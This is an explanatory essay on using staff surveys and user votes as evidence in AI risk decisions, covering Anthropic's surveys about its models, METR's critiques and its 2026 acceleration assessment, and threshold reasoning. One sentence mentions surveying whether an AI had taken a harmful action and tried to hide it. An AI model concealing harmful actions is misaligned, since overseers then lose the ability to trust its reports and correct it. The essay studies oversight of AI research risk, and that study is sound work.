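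There is good evidence that model rankings depend on the task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 arena votes from April to July 2025 by the subject of the prompt and ranked 53 models separately for each subject. The rankings for some subjects, such as home maintenance, correlated above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing, so a data analyst had good reason to distrust the overall ranking that summer.

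The same figures suggest that differences in needs are only part of the explanation. Even the most unusual topic's ranking correlated more strongly with the overall ranking than the average individual's did in Gârbacea and colleagues' study, where the average correlation was at most 0.43. The two datasets cover different models and years, and people also differ in the style they like. But it would be surprising if differences in tasks alone moved a typical user's ranking so far from the pooled one, since having so few votes per person would produce much of that gap anyway.

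Jung, Lee and colleagues also found votes that look like noise. Over 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", to which many of the models gave almost the same reply. Users still picked a winner 79% of the time. On mathematics problems where one answer was right and the other wrong, they picked the right one only 74% of the time. Some of these problems were tax and discount calculations, where a wrong answer is of no use to anyone. When both answers were right, users still chose a winner 56% of the time. The winning answers were concise about as often as they were elaborate, which could reflect either different tastes or arbitrary choices.

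Asking people to judge the same pair of answers again some weeks later, without the models' names, would help to distinguish real needs from unreliable judgments. Someone who reverses their choice half the time has no stable preference to respect, unlike someone who always prefers the shorter answer. Consistency would not be enough to show a need, because a person can also consistently prefer confident mistakes. Researchers would also have to check whether the answers are correct, where that is possible.

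If stable differences in users' needs turn out to explain much of the disagreement, the argument for using impressions still holds, but the pooled ranking becomes a worse criterion. About 30% of the prompts in the 2025 votes were about programming, and Chiang and colleagues had expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The overall ranking therefore gives most weight to the needs of a particular group. A legal benchmark should be compared with the opinions of lawyers who have used the models for legal work, and a low correlation with the general arena would not be a reason to reject it.

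## Staff impressions as evidence in AI risk decisions

AI researchers should know whether a model can do AI research, just as lawyers are the natural people to ask about a legal benchmark. When Anthropic's automated tests stopped being informative, it asked its own researchers what its models could do and used their answers to help decide whether the models were dangerous.

A model that can do research with little human help could cause a catastrophe by speeding up work on more powerful AI, or on weapons, before anyone had prepared for the results. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or from Anthropic's less capable models, was very low. Anthropic focused on AI research, the field its staff know best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields.

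Anthropic framed this as a question of whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for one of its entry-level researchers (L4) within three months. The question allowed for modest improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on its own.

Low scores on automated tests were once enough to rule out the risk that an AI model could do a researcher's job, because a model that fails at short research tasks can't do the whole job. High scores don't show that it can, because the job also involves choosing what to work on and noticing when a result makes no sense. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the results to rule anything out. The company therefore based its conclusion about this risk mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks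 from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Three surveys

Anthropic surveyed its staff about at least three models and published results in the models' system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. METR lists those surveys' sample sizes in a footnote to its own survey of 349 technical workers.

| Model | Who answered | What Anthropic asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
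| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | How much more productive the model made them | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 11 chose the lowest option, "<50% chance", and five did not |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 people in a Slack poll | How productive they were compared with using no AI | About 4x |

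The productivity question and the replacement question measure different things. A researcher may get four times as much done with a model that could never do the job alone, as an accountant does with a spreadsheet. So the 4x figure for Mythos Preview doesn't show that the model was close to replacing anyone. Developers in METR's 2025 trial also got this kind of estimate badly wrong.

The figure would still be alarming if it were accurate. In its response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research asked Anthropic to say whether the survey mostly captured "vibes" that had little to do with its exact wording. It suggested that a third party question employees, managers and leaders instead, and that Anthropic give its own considered estimate. Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys out of its system cards if it thought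 they revealed little.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

METR published its review of the February report in May 2026. It had seen the survey questions and some other private material.

Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But five of the 16 had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no", reasoning that he or she "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

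Even the corrected result gives little information about the risk. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would tick the same box as someone who put it at 1%. The published result would have been the same if all 15 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have steered people. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read in its first sentence that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level of Anthropic's safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which an employee could easily take as the expected answer.

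The follow-up messages are another possible source of bias, because Anthropic sent them only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think anyone had been strongly pressured. But correcting errors in only one direction lowers the result even without pressure. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think a model meets the threshold, and one person in five misreads the question and ticks the opposite box. Thirty-two people will then say the model meets the threshold, 16 of them by mistake. If the company talks to all 32 and clears up every misunderstanding, 16 will remain. Nobody contacts the four who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the company reports 16% when the true figure is 20%.

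METR called the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues. It considered the missing low probabilities significant, along with the assumption that staff can judge such things accurately. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the upper limit of what it might do with better tools.

Two further objections concerned the argument around the survey. The first was that Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, although METR thought this likely. The second was that a model could be dangerous without replacing researchers entirely. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up greatly.

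METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this mostly on evidence from outside the original report, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of credible public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report.

Much of this outside evidence became available only after the public had used the model for months. Anthropic had to decide before the release, when most people who had used Opus 4.6 were its own employees. The conclusion being right does not mean the survey was a sound basis for it at the time.

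### How to ask better questions

The simplest remedy METR suggests is a finer scale, which could add an option such as "very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people enter any percentage. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% one, but a finer scale would at least show whether several researchers thought the chance was 30%.

It also recommends neutral wording and a larger sample. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model meets the threshold, up to about 17% of all staff could still think so, at the usual 95% confidence level:

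1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

With 130 respondents, the limit falls to about 2%. Both figures assume that respondents answer independently and are typical of the staff. Surveying 130 people instead of 16 also doesn't fix a badly worded question. METR therefore wants Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

For productivity surveys, METR recommends asking about the value of people's work instead of its speed, since AI can speed up unimportant tasks. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents think of everything they now do with AI and estimate how long it would take by hand, so their answers probably include many tasks they would have skipped before they had AI.

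METR would also ask managers, or staff who study productivity, though managers who chose the tools can have their own reasons for optimism.

METR also proposes surveying the same people repeatedly, so that researchers can compare what respondents expected with what they later report. This would suit the replacement question well, because it asks about the next three months and the company could then check whether the model had become able to do the job. The company would need a record covering several models to judge whose forecasts deserved weight, since a single check would reveal little about anyone's judgement.

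### Why a company would ask its staff at all

METR doesn't recommend dropping the surveys, despite their many faults. Surveys are cheap and quick, and they cover many kinds of work. Benchmarks are easier to repeat exactly but often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Randomised trials are better controlled but cost far more, and they become more expensive as AI improves because the work done without AI takes relatively longer.

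Surveys can also answer questions that a benchmark of research tasks can't. METR asked its respondents what AI tools were allowed to do without permission, how people reviewed the tools' work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide it. A respondent's reason for thinking a model couldn't replace a junior colleague may also be more useful than the probability they give, because researchers can build a test for the ability they say is missing.

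Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from AI companies. Staff at these companies also use models that no outsider has tried. These are good reasons to collect staff impressions, but also reasons to want an independent group to collect them, since Anthropic benefits if the answers allow it to release a model.

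### The assessment of November 2026

A more independent inquiry followed later that year. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists employee surveys. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so only Anthropic's staff could describe working with them.

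METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

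Staff impressions carried much less weight. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work, and the October average was about 12x. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The interviews were more useful for explaining the trend. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but the staff disagreed about its share. People can accurately describe how their work has changed without knowing how much each change contributes to a better model.

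Outsiders cannot judge how much weight the private evidence carried. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of material withheld, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

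METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team was not unanimous about the overall estimate. The 80% figure is subjective and its basis is largely hidden, so for an outside reader it is itself an expert impression. It is far better evidence than an emoji poll because it comes from people who examined records and had no model to sell, but outside readers cannot check it.

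### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a 12x speed-up in individual employees' work and a 2x speed-up in the company's progress can both be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into its training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. AI assistance mainly speeds up progress on the algorithms. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making researchers faster doesn't speed up discoveries by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case discoveries speed up by the square root of the increase in labour.

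Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms, and L the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by

(1 − s) + s√L.

Cotra's figures imply that s is between about one half and two thirds. Putting the staff's own estimates into the formula gives these results:

| Staff estimate (L) | Overall speed-up if s = 1/2 | Overall speed-up if s = 2/3 |
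|---|---|---|
| 2 (Opus 4.5, median) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 (Mythos Preview) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 (internal model, October 2026) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The formula does not account for good ideas getting harder to find. Including this effect would lower the last row most and bring it closer to METR's estimate. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of progress. After allowing for the same effect, she concludes that labour must have increased about tenfold, which she notes is surprisingly close to the staff's 12x.

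That agreement supports the poll only a little. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it would change a great deal if she gave experiments a different weight. With her equal weights for labour and experiments, discoveries speed up 2.5 times when labour increases just over sixfold. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the same speedup would take less than a fourfold increase. The poll also asked people how much faster they worked, which may overstate how much more useful work they did.

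The conversion matters for safety decisions because an error in the survey can put a company on the wrong side of a threshold. If staff report 12x but the true figure is 4x, the implied speed-up is between 1.5 and 1.7 rather than more than 2.

Kwa, another METR researcher, avoids self-reports by inferring the gain from how much code Anthropic produces. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. A much larger increase would suggest that AI has sped up the other work too. But people may also write more code that isn't worth having when coding takes less effort, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

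### Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold defined by the rate of progress. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that a speedup above two seemed plausible. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speedup as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

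METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public wording made the result seem clearer than it was.

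At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought Anthropic already had. In an amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had now met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. The decision therefore rested partly on a forecast, and outsiders can see little of the evidence behind it.

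### Errors in either direction

The surveys could mislead in opposite directions. A productivity question probably gives figures that are too high, because people count unimportant work that AI made easy. That could cause unnecessary alarm or lead investors to expect too much. The wording and follow-ups of the replacement question for Opus 4.6 favoured low answers, and an answer that is too low could let a company release a dangerous model without the right safeguards. Averaging the answers would not cancel the errors, because the questions concern different abilities.

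Automatically discounting staff reports is also risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated a speedup of about 2 times. The developer trial of early 2025 was a reasonable basis for scepticism, but it measured people using much weaker tools, so its result can't serve as a fixed correction for later surveys.

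How precise the answers need to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that failing to add safeguards to a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as adding them to a safe one. A company that wants to limit the expected harm should add them whenever

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. That is any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. The lowest option in the Opus 4.6 survey covered everything from 0% to 50%, so even perfectly honest and accurate answers could not have shown which side of that line the model was on.
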